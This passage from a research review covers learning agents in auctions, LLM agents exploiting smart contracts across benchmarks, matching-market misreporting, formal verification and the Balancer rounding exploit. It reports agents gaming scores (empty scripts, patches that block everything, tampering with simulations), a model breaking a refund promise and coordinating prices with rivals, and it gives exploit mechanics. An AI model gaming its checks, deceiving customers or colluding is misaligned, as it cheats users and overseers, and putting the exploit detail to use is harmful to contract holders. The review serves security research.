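The good result for first-price auctions does not extend to Overture's old format, which sold several advertising places. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated two advertisers with equal values competing for two places, one of which drew half as many clicks as the other. When both advertisers reported their true values to their software, the auctioneer received 31 percent of the total value. When both misreported strategically, one exaggerated its value as much as possible, the other understated its value somewhat, and the auctioneer's share fell to 11 percent.

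Users can gain by lying to their own learning agents because the lie changes what other agents learn to do. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows this in a market where two firms choose how much to produce. Each unit costs 1/2 to make, and the price is 1 minus total output. When both firms tell their software the true cost, each produces 1/6 and earns 1/36. If one firm tells its software that its cost is only 3/8, it produces 1/4, the rival's software learns to cut output to 1/8, and the lying firm's profit rises to 1/32. When both firms misreport as well as they can, each earns only 1/50, and customers benefit from a lower price.

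These results depend on stable conditions. Kolumbus and Nisan kept each bidder's value fixed for the whole run. Aggarwal and colleagues cite earlier work in which each bidder's value changed at random in every auction, and no-regret learners did learn to bid truthfully under second-price rules. They argue that the most important factor is whether the ranking of the bidders stays the same. A tester should therefore give the bidding software realistic sequences of values.

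Aggarwal and colleagues cite a 2018 proof that a seller who knows the buyer uses a mean-based learner can design a non-truthful auction that takes essentially all of the buyer's gains. But *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* cites a 2024 proof that nobody can manipulate certain gradient-based learners in repeated first-price auctions.

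### Bidding to a budget or a target

Many advertisers give their bidding software a budget or a required return instead of a value. The software then does not maximise value minus payment, so the proof that truthful bidding is optimal in second-price auctions does not apply.

Suppose the software tries to win as much value as it can while getting at least one dollar of value for every dollar it spends. Two ads are worth 10 dollars each, and the highest rival bids are 5 and 13 dollars. Truthful bids of 10 win only the first ad. Bids of 14 win both for 18 dollars. Since the ads are worth 20 dollars together, the software still meets its target even though it overpays for the second.

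Yeganeh Alimohammadi, Aranyak Mehta and Andres Perlroth proved in 2023 that in both first-price and second-price auctions, an advertiser can sometimes win more by giving its bidding software a false budget or cost target. First-price auctions avoid the problem if the software must scale all its bids by the same factor, but that restriction makes the software less effective. The incentive to misreport is also weaker when competition is strong for every ad.

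Bidders' objective affects revenue even without misreporting. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2023), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, studied software that maximises return on investment, meaning profit divided by price. For an ad worth 0.8, lowering the price from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the return from 100 to 300 percent, which strongly favours low bids. With two such bidders, values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a minimum price of 0.05, their formula gives an equilibrium bid of about 0.21 for this ad, compared with about 0.40 for bidders who maximise profit.

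A first-price auction therefore earns less than a second-price auction from these bidders. In simulations where only one of two bidders maximised return on investment, switching from second-price to first-price rules reduced revenue by up to 30 percent. Some exchanges reported losses after making this switch. Bichler and colleagues argue that such losses don't necessarily indicate collusion, and that bidding records alone cannot show whether bidders colluded because outsiders don't know what the ads were worth to each bidder.

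### Q-learners that underbid

The best-known evidence that learning programs can hold prices down in auctions comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022). Two Q-learners repeatedly bid against each other for an item they both valued at 1, in either first-price or second-price auctions. They chose among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. Competition should push both bids to 0.95 in either format. Over 1,000 runs of a million auctions each, average revenue was 0.95 in second-price auctions and 0.24 in first-price auctions.

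The learners kept no record of past bids, so they could not have been punishing each other. Banchio and Skrzypacz attribute the difference between the auction formats to what a winner learns. If both learners bid 0.20 in a first-price auction, each wins half the time and earns 0.40 on average. If one moves to 0.25, it wins every auction and earns 0.75. The loser's estimates fall until it tries other bids, and the two may meet again at 0.25, where each earns only 0.375 on average. Both still have a higher estimate for 0.20, so they drift back to it. A winner in a first-price auction also gains by lowering its bid to just above the loser's. In a second-price auction, the winner's bid doesn't affect the price, so it gains nothing by lowering its bid.

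The researchers tested other explanations. When they allowed the learners to experiment only with neighbouring bids, the pattern hardly changed. When they started both learners at 0.40, bids returned to competitive levels in the second-price auction but not in the first-price auction.

Telling each bidder the lowest bid that would have won removed most of the problem. A learner with this information can update its estimate of every bid after every auction, including a bid of 0.20 that would have lost. Revenue in the first-price auction then rose to nearly the competitive level. Google began providing this information when it adopted first-price auctions in 2019. The remedy works only if the platform reports the figure honestly.

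Later work suggests that the original result depends on the algorithms and their settings. Bichler and colleagues reproduced it and then changed the settings. The learners had started with an estimate of 100 for every bid, more than any bid could be worth to them, and had weighted future rewards almost as heavily as immediate ones. With starting estimates of zero and steady experimentation, they reached the competitive bids. Giving less weight to the future brought their bids closer to the competitive level. A Q-learner that faced Exp3, a no-regret bandit algorithm, also learned to bid competitively. A few pairings of Q-learners with other simple algorithms still ended in low bids.

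Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, proved that Q-learners of this type eventually reach the competitive outcome in both formats if they keep experimenting at a very low rate. But this can take too long to help a seller. In their simulations of auctions where the winner pays a mix of its own bid and the rival's, the time to reach equilibrium rose very steeply as the weight on the winner's own bid increased. Banchio and Skrzypacz had already run a first-price auction for 100 million rounds with constant experimentation, and bids stayed low for most of that time.

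### Comparing rules for spectrum auctions

Governments sell radio frequencies to telephone companies in auctions that are too complicated to solve analytically. Many use a clock auction, in which prices rise in rounds and each company states how many licences it wants at the current prices, until demand no longer exceeds supply. In 2024, Greg d'Eon, Neil Newman and Kevin Leyton-Brown trained reinforcement learners to bid against each other in simulated clock auctions. Two versions of one rule led to substantially different outcomes because the bidders changed their strategies in complex ways, which a simulation with fixed bidding strategies would not have shown.

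They also found the method difficult to use, because it was hard to verify that training had finished and separate runs could end in different equilibria. Graf, Zobernig and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Performance of Deep Reinforcement Learning to find Nash Equilibria*, had similar problems in a much simpler auction with a known equilibrium. Their learners reached it in up to 99 percent of runs with the best settings, but far less reliably with others. Data scaling also affected how strongly the learners competed. A tester comparing two auction rules should therefore repeat the comparison under several training settings and trust a difference only if it appears in most of them.

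### Learners in use in 2025 and 2026

Advertising companies do not publish their bidding software, so the relevance of these experiments is partly a guess. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in real pricing systems. Research on display advertising mostly uses bandit algorithms. Bichler and colleagues, who have worked with firms that bid for advertisers, think a mix of different algorithms is most likely in practice. The 0.24 revenue figure is therefore a poor forecast for a modern advertising exchange. Bidders' incentive to misinform their own software is a more realistic concern, because it arises with mean-based learners, which include several common bandit algorithms.

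A theorem in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, June 2026) helps to separate the learners that can collude from those that cannot. Two programs competing on price in a standard market model end up close to the competitive price if both learn to avoid any action that another action has beaten in almost every round so far. This covers all mean-based learners but not Q-learners, which can accept a lower payoff now for a higher one later. No-regret learning does not guarantee competitive prices, since Nisan and Zerah constructed no-regret learners that reach arbitrarily high prices.

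This result does not fix the loss of revenue in the second-price auction, where a learner that always loses still has no reason to stop bidding low.

Language-model agents can also plan ahead, so the theorem does not cover them. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) tested them in the same first-price setting as the Q-learners and reports that the collusion it found among sellers extends to auctions. This happened even though the agents knew the lowest bid that would have won, the same information that made Q-learners competitive. They may respond better to advice. When Zhu and colleagues told newer models that a bid in a second-price auction determines whether they win but not what they pay, the models bid much better, and similar reassurance reduced false rankings in matching markets.

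## Using language-model agents as testers

Language-model agents were bidders in the auction experiments, but they can also work as testers. An agent reads the mechanism's rules or code, forms a hypothesis about a flaw, writes a test, runs it on a private copy of the system, and revises the hypothesis if the test fails.

A trained policy has to learn each mechanism from scratch. Hou and colleagues needed about two million episodes for their experiments with several attackers. A language-model agent needs no training on the particular mechanism and can find relevant actions by reading the code. For example, it could find the two actions behind the bZx attack, which Zhou and colleagues had to add to their solver by hand. However, an agent's failure to find an exploit doesn't prove that none exists, whereas a solver can rule out a particular sequence of trades.

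The two kinds of agent also improve differently. In *CyberChainBench*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) plotted the best profit an agent had achieved after each step. Agents typically spent many steps at zero while they studied the code, then made a small test transaction and took most of the money within a few more steps. A tester who stops a run because it has earned nothing so far may therefore stop just before the agent succeeds.

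### Reproducing real thefts

Most of the evidence comes from smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues introduced SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Each attempt runs as follows:

1. The test program makes a private copy of the blockchain as it stood at a chosen block.
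2. It gives the agent the contract's source code, information about its balances, and a million coins of the blockchain's own currency.
3. The agent writes an attack script, runs it on the copy, reads the result and rewrites the script, for up to an hour.
4. The test program runs the final script and counts a success if the agent's balance has risen by at least 0.1 coins, a threshold that excludes tiny arbitrages.

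With up to eight attempts per contract, ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts and took 550 million dollars in simulated money. The models may have read about many of the original thefts during training, so the 34 contracts robbed after their training data ended are more informative. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, worth up to 4.6 million dollars. That is a success rate of 56 percent, compared with 51 percent for the ten models on all 405 contracts, which suggests that memory does not explain the result.

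Somebody had already exploited a flaw in each of these contracts. To test agents on contracts with no known flaws, Xiao and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 once each on copies of 2,849 recently deployed ones. Each agent found two new flaws, with a combined value of $3,694. GPT-5's runs cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which left a profit of $218.

Both flaws were coding mistakes. One contract had a calculator meant to show users their rewards, but each use credited the caller with extra tokens. The other collected fees for a token's creator but let anyone claim them if the creator had not named a recipient. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money at risk in the first contract. A real attacker used the second flaw to take about $1,000 four days after the agent found it.

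The small profit is a poor guide to what an attacker could earn today, because most of the money was spent on contracts where the agent found nothing, and an attacker could skip the least promising ones. A cost of 1.22 dollars is trivial for a designer with one mechanism to protect. GPT-5 found nothing in the 2,847 remaining contracts, but nobody knows how many of them contain flaws it missed.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported results on 12 newer thefts, all from after the models' training data ended. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users, exploited all 12 within eight attempts each and took $35 million in simulated money. The next-best model took about $20 million. By the reasoning used earlier for planted flaws, 12 successes out of 12 make a true success rate above about 78 percent very likely,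 but only for similar thefts and with eight attempts at each.

Cheng and colleagues also calculated that the simulated revenue of Anthropic's best models had been doubling every 0.7 months. Revenue is a poor measure of skill because a few high-value contracts dominate the totals. Two flaws accounted for 92 percent of the value in the earlier set of 19. But revenue does show how thoroughly an agent exploits a flaw. On one contract, GPT-5 took 1.12 million dollars from a single pool, while Opus 4.5 took 3.5 million by applying the same flaw to every pool it affected. A tester therefore needs both the number of flaws found, to judge the search, and the revenue, to judge how urgent a repair is.

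### Agents that find the flaw but cannot use it

Other researchers have reported much weaker results. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* describes a February 2026 benchmark that the company built with the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec. It tests agents on contract flaws from Code4rena, a site where auditors compete to find such flaws. The best agent detected 45.6 percent of 120 flaws and exploited 72.2 percent of a selected subset, so the designers concluded that finding flaws was the main obstacle.

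In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) tested agents on 22 thefts that took place after mid-February 2026, later than the release of every model they used. The best agent detected 65 percent of the flaws behind the thefts, but in 110 attempts, no agent turned a flaw into a profitable attack.

This is hard to reconcile with SCONE-bench, where models of about the same age exploited more than half of the unfamiliar cases. The most likely explanation is that SCONE-bench gave its agents more help. It provided a large sum of money, the relevant balances and a tool for finding the best route between two tokens, and allowed eight attempts. Peng and colleagues' agents had to look up the state of the blockchain and obtain the tokens for the attack themselves. If so, a tester who wants to treat a failed search as evidence of security should give the agent every tool a well-prepared attacker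 would have.

Peng and colleagues cite an EVMbench experiment in which hints from a human raised an agent's exploitation score from 65.2 to 95.7 percent. A mechanism's designers could easily supply such hints, since they know which parts of it they trust least.

CyberChainBench, released by Huang and colleagues in June 2026, contains 541 real thefts and sets three separate tasks. In the detection task, the agent must name the type of flaw and the faulty function. In the exploitation task, the agent is always given that information as a hint and must write an attack. Its score is its profit as a percentage of the real thief's, capped at 100 percent. In the patching task, the agent must change the code so that the original attack fails and ordinary past transactions still work. GPT-5.5 had the best overall results, scoring 37.5 percent on detection, 43.7 percent on exploitation and 23.4 percent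 on patching.

The patching score is low mainly because agents broke the contract's normal functions while blocking the attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped the attack in 98.9 percent of cases but preserved normal use in only 1.1 percent. A designer who lets an agent repair a mechanism therefore has to test ordinary trades as carefully as attacks.

An agent's cost did not reliably predict how well it performed. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.6 percent on exploiting flaws at $0.37 per case, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.2 percent at $14.92. Remembering past thefts seems to have helped agents recognise flaws more than exploit them. On thefts from 2025 or later, Opus 4.7's detection score fell from 36.3 to 20.9 percent, while its exploitation score fell less, from 44.9 to 38.8 percent.

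| Test | Cases | What the agent received | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench (Xiao and colleagues) | 34 thefts after training | Source code, balances, large capital; eight attempts | 19 exploited by three models together |
| Updated SCONE-bench (Cheng and colleagues) | 12 thefts reported in 2026 | Contracts to attack in simulation; eight attempts | 12 exploited by Mythos Preview |
| EVMbench (OpenAI) | Selected flaws from audit contests | Source code and a blank test blockchain | 72.2% exploited |
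| Recent incidents (Peng and colleagues) | 22 thefts after mid-February 2026 | A copy of the blockchain, without hints | None exploited; 65% detected |
| CyberChainBench (Huang and colleagues) | 200 thefts in the exploitation task | Type of flaw and faulty function | 43.7% of the thieves' profit, on average |

These percentages measure different things, so the table can't be used to rank the models. The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed EVMbench and found that its test cases include at least four supposedly severe flaws that nobody could exploit in practice. The models all date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better.

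OpenAI observed that agents asked to find every flaw sometimes stop after finding one. They do better at exploiting flaws, where they have a clear goal and can keep trying until they have taken all the money. It therefore makes sense to repair each flaw the agent finds and then run the agent again.

### Coding errors and economic flaws

A tester of economic rules needs to know how many of these flaws are economic. SCONE-bench and CyberChainBench both draw on DeFiHackLabs, a public collection of blockchain thefts. Huang and colleagues sorted their 541 cases by what was wrong in the code:

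- accounting errors: 32 percent
- reliance on a price that an attacker can distort: 23 percent
- missing limits on who may do what: 18 percent
- unchecked inputs: 17 percent
- repeated calls of the kind used against The DAO: 9 percent

The last three groups are mostly ordinary coding errors, while the price cases are economic flaws like the one at Harvest. Accounting errors lie in between. For example, the exchange Balancer lost more than 120 million dollars in November 2025 through a rounding error, an arithmetic mistake that mattered because traders could profit from it. Agents also had trouble with this boundary, and their most common mistake was to label accounting errors as price manipulation.

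Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Price is Only the Symptom*, instead looked for attacks in which a program relied on an economic quantity that an attacker could change, such as a price, an exchange rate or a pool's reserves. They counted 177 such attacks among the 754 incidents in DeFiHackLabs. With cases from other collections, they assembled 276 attacks, which cost victims about 524 million dollars between October 2020 and March 2026.

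In one example, thieves attacked the token XDK in February 2026 by exploiting its recycling rule, which removed XDK from a trading pool without removing the matching share of the other asset. If a pool holds 1,000 units of each asset and the rule removes 500 XDK, the quoted price of XDK doubles even though nobody has bought any. The attacker triggered the rule repeatedly and then sold XDK at the inflated price. A tool that watches only for suspicious price movements would detect the price increase but not the flaw in the recycling rule that caused it.

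Wu and colleagues ran seven existing detection tools on their collection, and the best identified 50.4 percent of the attacks. Most of these tools search for known patterns, so they miss flaws that depend on what a particular quantity is supposed to mean. A language-model agent might do better because it can infer a rule's purpose from comments and documentation. Makina, a program that lost 5.1 million dollars in January 2026, is on Wu and colleagues' list of economic attacks, and only Mythos Preview exploited it in Cheng and colleagues' test. So at least one newer model can exploit an economic flaw, but one case isn't enough to conclude that newer models are good at this in general.

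Success on the easier coding errors is weaker evidence. Six of Peng and colleagues' 22 flaws were familiar types, such as missing access limits, and all or nearly all of the agents detected them. An agent's score on audit findings, such as EVMbench's, is also weaker evidence of how well it handles economic rules than its score on real thefts, because fewer audit findings involve economic flaws. Only 91 of the 1,283 severe audit findings that Wu and colleagues examined, about 7 percent, were economic, compared with 23 percent of the thefts in DeFiHackLabs. Auditors may overlook economic flaws more often, or thieves may prefer them.

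Nearly all the cases in CyberChainBench also fit in a single transaction, so they do not test whether an agent can find a scheme that takes weeks, such as the rating fraud in the example marketplace.

### Misreporting in matching markets

Many mechanisms have rules that an agent could exploit but no code that it could attack. Matching rules, which assign students to schools or doctors to hospitals without prices, make a good test because theorists know which ones reward people for misreporting their preferences.

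Under the Boston rule, once common in American cities, each school first fills its places with students who listed it first, and these decisions are final. Suppose three schools have one place each. Ann prefers X, then Y, then Z. Ben also lists X first, and X prefers Ben. Cy lists Y first, although Y prefers Ann to Cy. If Ann is honest, X rejects her, Y has already accepted Cy, and she ends up at Z. If she falsely lists Y first, she gets Y. Under deferred acceptance, schools accept students only provisionally, so Y drops Cy when Ann applies in the next round. Ann gets Y by being honest, and the rule is strategyproof for students.

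Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, had agents submit rankings of five institutions on behalf of five applicants. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash and knew everyone's true preferences. The study ran each combination of rule, preferences and setting 100 times. Under deferred acceptance, agents reported truthfully 95 percent of the time in two markets where human subjects had done so about 55 percent of the time. Under the Boston rule, agents misreported far more often, and those who did often got a better place than they would have by reporting truthfully.

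The result was less clear for efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, a more complicated rule that improves students' placements but gives up strategyproofness. In the same two markets, at least one applicant could gain by lying, but agents were truthful 87 percent of the time, and many of those who lied gained nothing or did worse. A designer who relied on this test could have concluded that the rule was safer than it is.

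A false report alone is not evidence of an exploit. Gemini agents misreported in roughly 10 to 30 percent of cases under top trading cycles, a rule in which applicants in effect exchange their priorities. The rule is strategyproof, meaning no applicant can gain by misreporting. A tester should therefore rerun the same market with an honest report in place of each false one, and record whether the false report got the agent a better outcome.

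Some of the agents also recalled textbook results, an advantage they would lose with a new mechanism. In their reasoning, they named the matching rule and its best strategy, although the instructions mentioned neither. However, the researchers ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning setting at "none" and didn't ask the agents to look for exploits, so a tester could probably get better results from the same models.

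### Attackers in a simulated marketplace

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (July 2026), Ng and Shen studied attackers that tried to damage a whole market. The simulated market was a barter economy of 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could produce one of three goods and benefited only from consuming the other two. When an agent received an offer, it could accept, refuse, or take the goods and deliver nothing.

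Ng and Shen compared eight sets of rules while adding 16 programmed cheats in stages. Honest agents did best with mediation, where a neutral program carries out a trade if both sides let it, so neither can cheat. Their total benefit was 1,556 units, compared with 1,209 when agents could only talk. Contracts with penalties did worse than talk alone because many agents refused to sign them.

The researchers then replaced the cheats with language-model attackers and revised the attackers' instructions five times. Under the most damaging version, the attackers sent honest agents private messages that cited a real trade and added a claim nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. They also flooded honest agents with bait proposals. Honest agents traded less with one another, and their total benefit fell by 13.3 percent.

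Ng and Shen conclude that the attackers could reduce honest agents' benefit under mediation but not eliminate it. The evidence is thin because they ran each version only once. The first version of the attack raised honest agents' benefit by 14 percent, so chance alone might produce differences as large as the 13.3 percent fall. They also count a market as robust if honest agents still gain something overall, which is an easy standard to meet. Even the market with no rules beyond conversation met it against the programmed cheats.

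The attackers aimed to cause harm, not to earn a profit, so they did not find an exploit. The experiment is still useful to a tester because it shows that an attack can work through conversation. A search limited to trades and bids would have missed such an attack.

### Agents that game the score

A tester who rewards agents for a health score, or for finding flaws, creates another mechanism they can exploit. Ng and Shen describe an experiment by Gallego (2026) in which language models wrote strategies for social dilemmas, situations where each participant gains by being selfish but all lose if everyone is. Giving the models four measures of social welfare as feedback made their strategies more cooperative, but Gallego also found that agents could raise the measures without making anyone better off, either by tampering with the state of the simulation or by bypassing the rules for how it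 changes.

Huang and colleagues had similar trouble while building CyberChainBench. An early version gave agents 0.3 points for any attack script that compiled, so some submitted empty ones. In the patching task, some agents made the faulty function reject every transaction. This blocked legitimate transactions as well as the attack, so the researchers began testing patches against past legitimate transactions.

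A search agent with access to the simulator's files could tamper with them in the same way and report a profit that no trader could make. Testers should keep the scoring program where the agent cannot change it.

### Agents that run shops and trade for users

When an agent runs a business, its behavior becomes part of the mechanism that people can exploit. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's report *Project Vend* describes how employees talked the agent into giving them discount codes and even free goods, and the shop lost money. In effect, anyone could get a lower price by asking persistently, an exploit that inspecting the payment software would not reveal.

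Agents can also exploit a market themselves. In Andon Labs' 2026 simulations of vending-machine businesses, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. It also persuaded rival agents to charge the same prices. The simulation rewarded the agent for the money it held at the end, and the agent had little to lose by keeping the refund. Real customers would complain or dispute the charge with their card company, so a tester would have to add those responses to the simulation before treating the unpaid refund as evidence of a flaw in a real shop.

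Agents that trade for users face attackers who are faster and better informed. According to *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce*, a 2026 survey, they are especially vulnerable to sandwich trades because they may lack the monitoring and evasive methods of specialised bots. The survey also warns that agents built on similar models may react similarly, so an attacker could use false news to make many of them buy or sell at once.

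*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) examines agents that invest cryptocurrency for the public. It cites evidence that most language-model agents fail to beat buying and holding shares, and that anyone who can see an agent's wallet can anticipate its trades and trade ahead of it. Hiding the trades does not fully solve the problem, because a proof it cites shows that a collective investment program cannot both treat its participants fairly and avoid losing profit to arbitrage.

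These weaknesses can help a tester, because language-model agents could replace some of the fixed-rule traders in simulated markets. An exploit that works against both kinds of trader is more likely to work against real participants, though language-model agents also have weaknesses that people do not share.

### Evidence that real thieves used AI

The public register *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) listed 289 reported cyberattacks of all kinds involving AI by 17 November 2026, 177 of them that year. It classes 146 as confirmed, meaning that a party such as the victim, an investigator or the company behind the model had direct evidence, for example recovered instructions to a model. In another 110, a credible firm or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as the style of the code. The remaining 33 are only suspected. Two or more independent publishers reported only 57 of the 289. In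 most cases, the AI assisted a person rather than acting alone.

Thefts from blockchains are particularly hard to classify. The ledger records every step of the attack but not how the thief found the flaw, so investigators rely on timing and style. In January 2026, for example, a thief took 26 million dollars from the program Truebit. BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says* reports that the thief's address had taken 5 ether from another program twelve days earlier. The analysis company Chainalysis concluded that the thief was searching contracts methodically and moving from small targets to large ones.

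That pattern is consistent with either an AI agent or a patient person using ordinary software. Truebit was one of the 12 cases in the updated SCONE-bench, and only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 exploited it. Anthropic had not released either model before the theft, and its older models failed in eight attempts. This makes it less likely that one of Anthropic's public models carried out the attack alone, but it doesn't rule out another company's model or a skilled thief who used AI for part of the work.

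Small thefts may be better evidence that hackers use AI. DL News reports that hackers now search even for contracts from which they can steal only a few hundred dollars, because AI does much of the tedious work. This is plausible, since the scan of 2,849 contracts cost 1.22 dollars per contract. But the evidence is circumstantial, because better conventional tools could have led hackers to make the same change.

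The biggest crypto thefts of 2026 could have happened without AI, according to an article on the website of the crypto exchange LCX. The security company CertiK attributed more than $444 million of losses in the first half of the year to compromised wallets, where a thief gains control of someone's account and doesn't need a flaw in the rules.

In November 2026, India's cybersecurity agency warned that AI-assisted attackers were abusing trusted business workflows to trigger unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026). A payment procedure is a set of rules much like a market's, and an attacker who finds a request that the procedure always approves can repeat that request. AI might help attackers find such a request or only help them write a convincing message. A firm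 would need to know which before deciding whether to change its procedure or train its staff.

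## Proving that a class of exploits cannot occur

When a search fails to find an exploit, a better search might still succeed. Formal verification can rule out a stated class of exploits in a model of the mechanism, because a proof covers every input and every sequence of actions the model allows. The proof's value depends on which exploits it covers and how closely the model matches the real system.

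### A pool that rounds the wrong way

A constant-product pool might hold 100 units of X and 10 of Y, charge no fees and trade only whole units. A trader who pays 5 X should receive 10 × 5/105 ≈ 0.476 Y. If the program rounds this up to 1 Y, the pool then holds 105 X and 9 Y. When the trader sells the Y back, the formula gives 105 × 1/10 = 10.5 X, which the program rounds down to 10. The trader has gained 5 X, and a second round trip gains another 5. Paying only 1 X at the start would gain 9 X, because it also buys 1 Y, which then sells for 10 X.

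To prove that a repaired pool is safe, a designer needs four things:

- a specification, which is a precise statement of what must hold. Here, no sequence of trades may leave the traders as a group with more of one asset and no less of the other.
- a model, which is a mathematical description of the rules. It consists of two whole-number reserves, the two possible trades and the rounding.
- an invariant, a statement that remains true after every permitted action. Here, the product of the reserves never falls below its starting value.
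- a proof that every trade preserves the invariant and that the specification follows from it.

The faulty pool breaks the invariant on the first trade, when the product falls from 1,000 to 105 × 9 = 945. Now suppose the pool always rounds its payments down. If it holds x and y units and a trader pays a units of X, the pool pays out b units of Y, where b is at most ya/(x + a). Therefore:

(x + a)(y − b) ≥ (x + a)(y − ya/(x + a)) = xy

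The same argument works for a trader who sells Y. Since no single trade can lower the product, no sequence of trades can. The traders therefore cannot gain any X without giving up some Y, because the pool would then hold less X and no more Y, and the product would have fallen.

Programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, Isabelle and Coq (now Rocq), check every step of a proof. Automated provers can also find the proof if the problem is simple enough.

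This specification covers the traders only as a group, so one trader can still gain at another's expense. In the earlier sandwich example, the bot profited at a user's expense while the product of the reserves stayed constant.

### The Balancer loss

Balancer's pools can hold several assets and use more general formulas than the constant product. An attacker robbed Balancer on 3 November 2025 by exploiting a rounding error in some of these pools. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for OpenZeppelin, put the loss at more than 120 million dollars across Balancer and other exchanges that had copied its code. BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) puts it above 125 million.

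The affected pools held assets that trade near a known exchange rate, such as ether and tokens that represent ether on deposit. A trader could name the amount they wanted to receive. The pool converted this amount to a common unit by multiplying it by the exchange rate, always rounding down, and then calculated what to charge. At a rate of about 1.058, a request for 17 of a token's smallest units should have counted as 17.99, but the pool counted it as 17, so it charged for about 5.5 percent less than it paid out. The smallest unit of most tokens is a tiny fraction of a coin, so the error is negligible in an ordinary trade.

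The attacker made the error significant by shrinking the pools. These pools traded their own shares, and Balancer let a trader run up debts during a batch of trades and settle them at the end. The attacker used borrowed shares to take out almost all of a pool's assets. According to Brener and colleagues, the attacker then repeated three trades, which set up the balances, bought a tiny amount (often 17 units) at the faulty price, and restored the balances. The repetitions lowered the value of the pool's shares, so the attacker could repay the borrowed shares cheaply and keep the difference.

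Four security companies had reviewed parts of this version of Balancer. Three have described their work: OpenZeppelin in the analysis by Brener and colleagues, Trail of Bits in *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025), and Certora in *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025). Each company has a commercial reason to stress what it was not asked to check, but their accounts are consistent.

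| Date | Company | What it examined | Why the flaw survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2021 | OpenZeppelin | Early pools and the central vault | These pools did not multiply by exchange rates, so the rounding was harmless |
| April 2021 | Trail of Bits | An early version of the code | The flaw was not there yet; the company found similar rounding problems |
| August–September 2021 | OpenZeppelin | Changes to one type of pool and its arithmetic | The new, vulnerable pools were outside the review |
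| October 2021 | Trail of Bits | Another new type of pool | The company reported the rounding problem but could not tell whether it was exploitable |
| 2022 | Certora | Stable pools, with formal proofs | The proved properties did not restrict the price of a trade |
| September 2022 | Trail of Bits | The type of pool that the attacker later drained | The review excluded the arithmetic library |

According to a comment in the original code, the rounding was safe unless somebody changed how the pool scaled its amounts. Balancer's developers made that change in July 2021 and added it to the vulnerable pools in September.

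Certora had proved that users' shares never add up to more than the recorded total, and that nobody can create shares without adding assets to the pool. Proofs of this kind rule out exploits that create money from nothing. They would not have revealed the fault in the example pool above, because every unit of X that the trader gains comes from the pool's reserves.

Certora has since named two properties that would have exposed the flaw: trading one token for another and back never yields more than the original amount, and no action lowers the value of a share. Even with the right property, the proofs might have missed the flaw, because Certora had simplified some of the pool's arithmetic to make them manageable, and it acknowledges that this can hide small rounding errors. For Balancer's next version, which the attack did not affect, Certora proved the first property for simplified pools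 and added ordinary tests where the full calculations were too complex for its prover.

### A formal limit on extractable value

Certora's proofs concerned one exchange, but an attacker can combine several programs, as in the bZx attack. *Clockwork Finance* (2021), by Babel, Daian, Kelkar and Juels, formally defines the most that an actor could take from the whole system. Let s be the current state of the blockchain and let S be the set of block sequences that an actor P has the power to produce from that state. The extractable value is then:

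EV(P, S, s) = the maximum over S of Σ (final balance − starting balance)

The sum covers all of P's accounts and counts only the blockchain's main currency, such as ether. An attacker who acquires other tokens has to sell them within the sequence for the gain to count. This rules out the false profits from inflated holdings described earlier.

The set S describes the attacker's powers. A miner can leave out or reorder other people's transactions and add its own, but it cannot change a transaction that somebody else signed. The definition covers only what is possible from the current state. If a miner can earn 1 ether now, or 10 ether after somebody else changes a contract, the extractable value is 1 ether until that change happens.

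The four researchers built a tool to search for this maximum and prove that no strategy exceeds a given amount. They modelled the exchanges Uniswap V1, Uniswap V2 and SushiSwap, and the lending program MakerDAO. The tool starts from models of what each contract's code can do, instead of the hand-written list of trading actions that DeFiPoser needed.

The models over-approximate the contracts, meaning that they allow everything the real code allows and also some transactions it would reject. For example, the Uniswap model ignores the deadlines that users can set for their trades. This simplifies the search, and the errors go in only one direction:

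- If no strategy in the model extracts more than a certain amount, no corresponding strategy can do so on the real contracts.
- If the model does allow a profitable strategy, the real contracts might still reject it. The tool therefore replays the strategy on a copy of the blockchain, which takes 39 milliseconds on average.

The researchers checked the models by running them on past transactions. The models of the three exchanges ended in exactly the same state as the real blockchain. The MakerDAO model matched only up to the first forced sale of a borrower's collateral, because it left out the auction used for such sales.

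### What the tool proved and estimated

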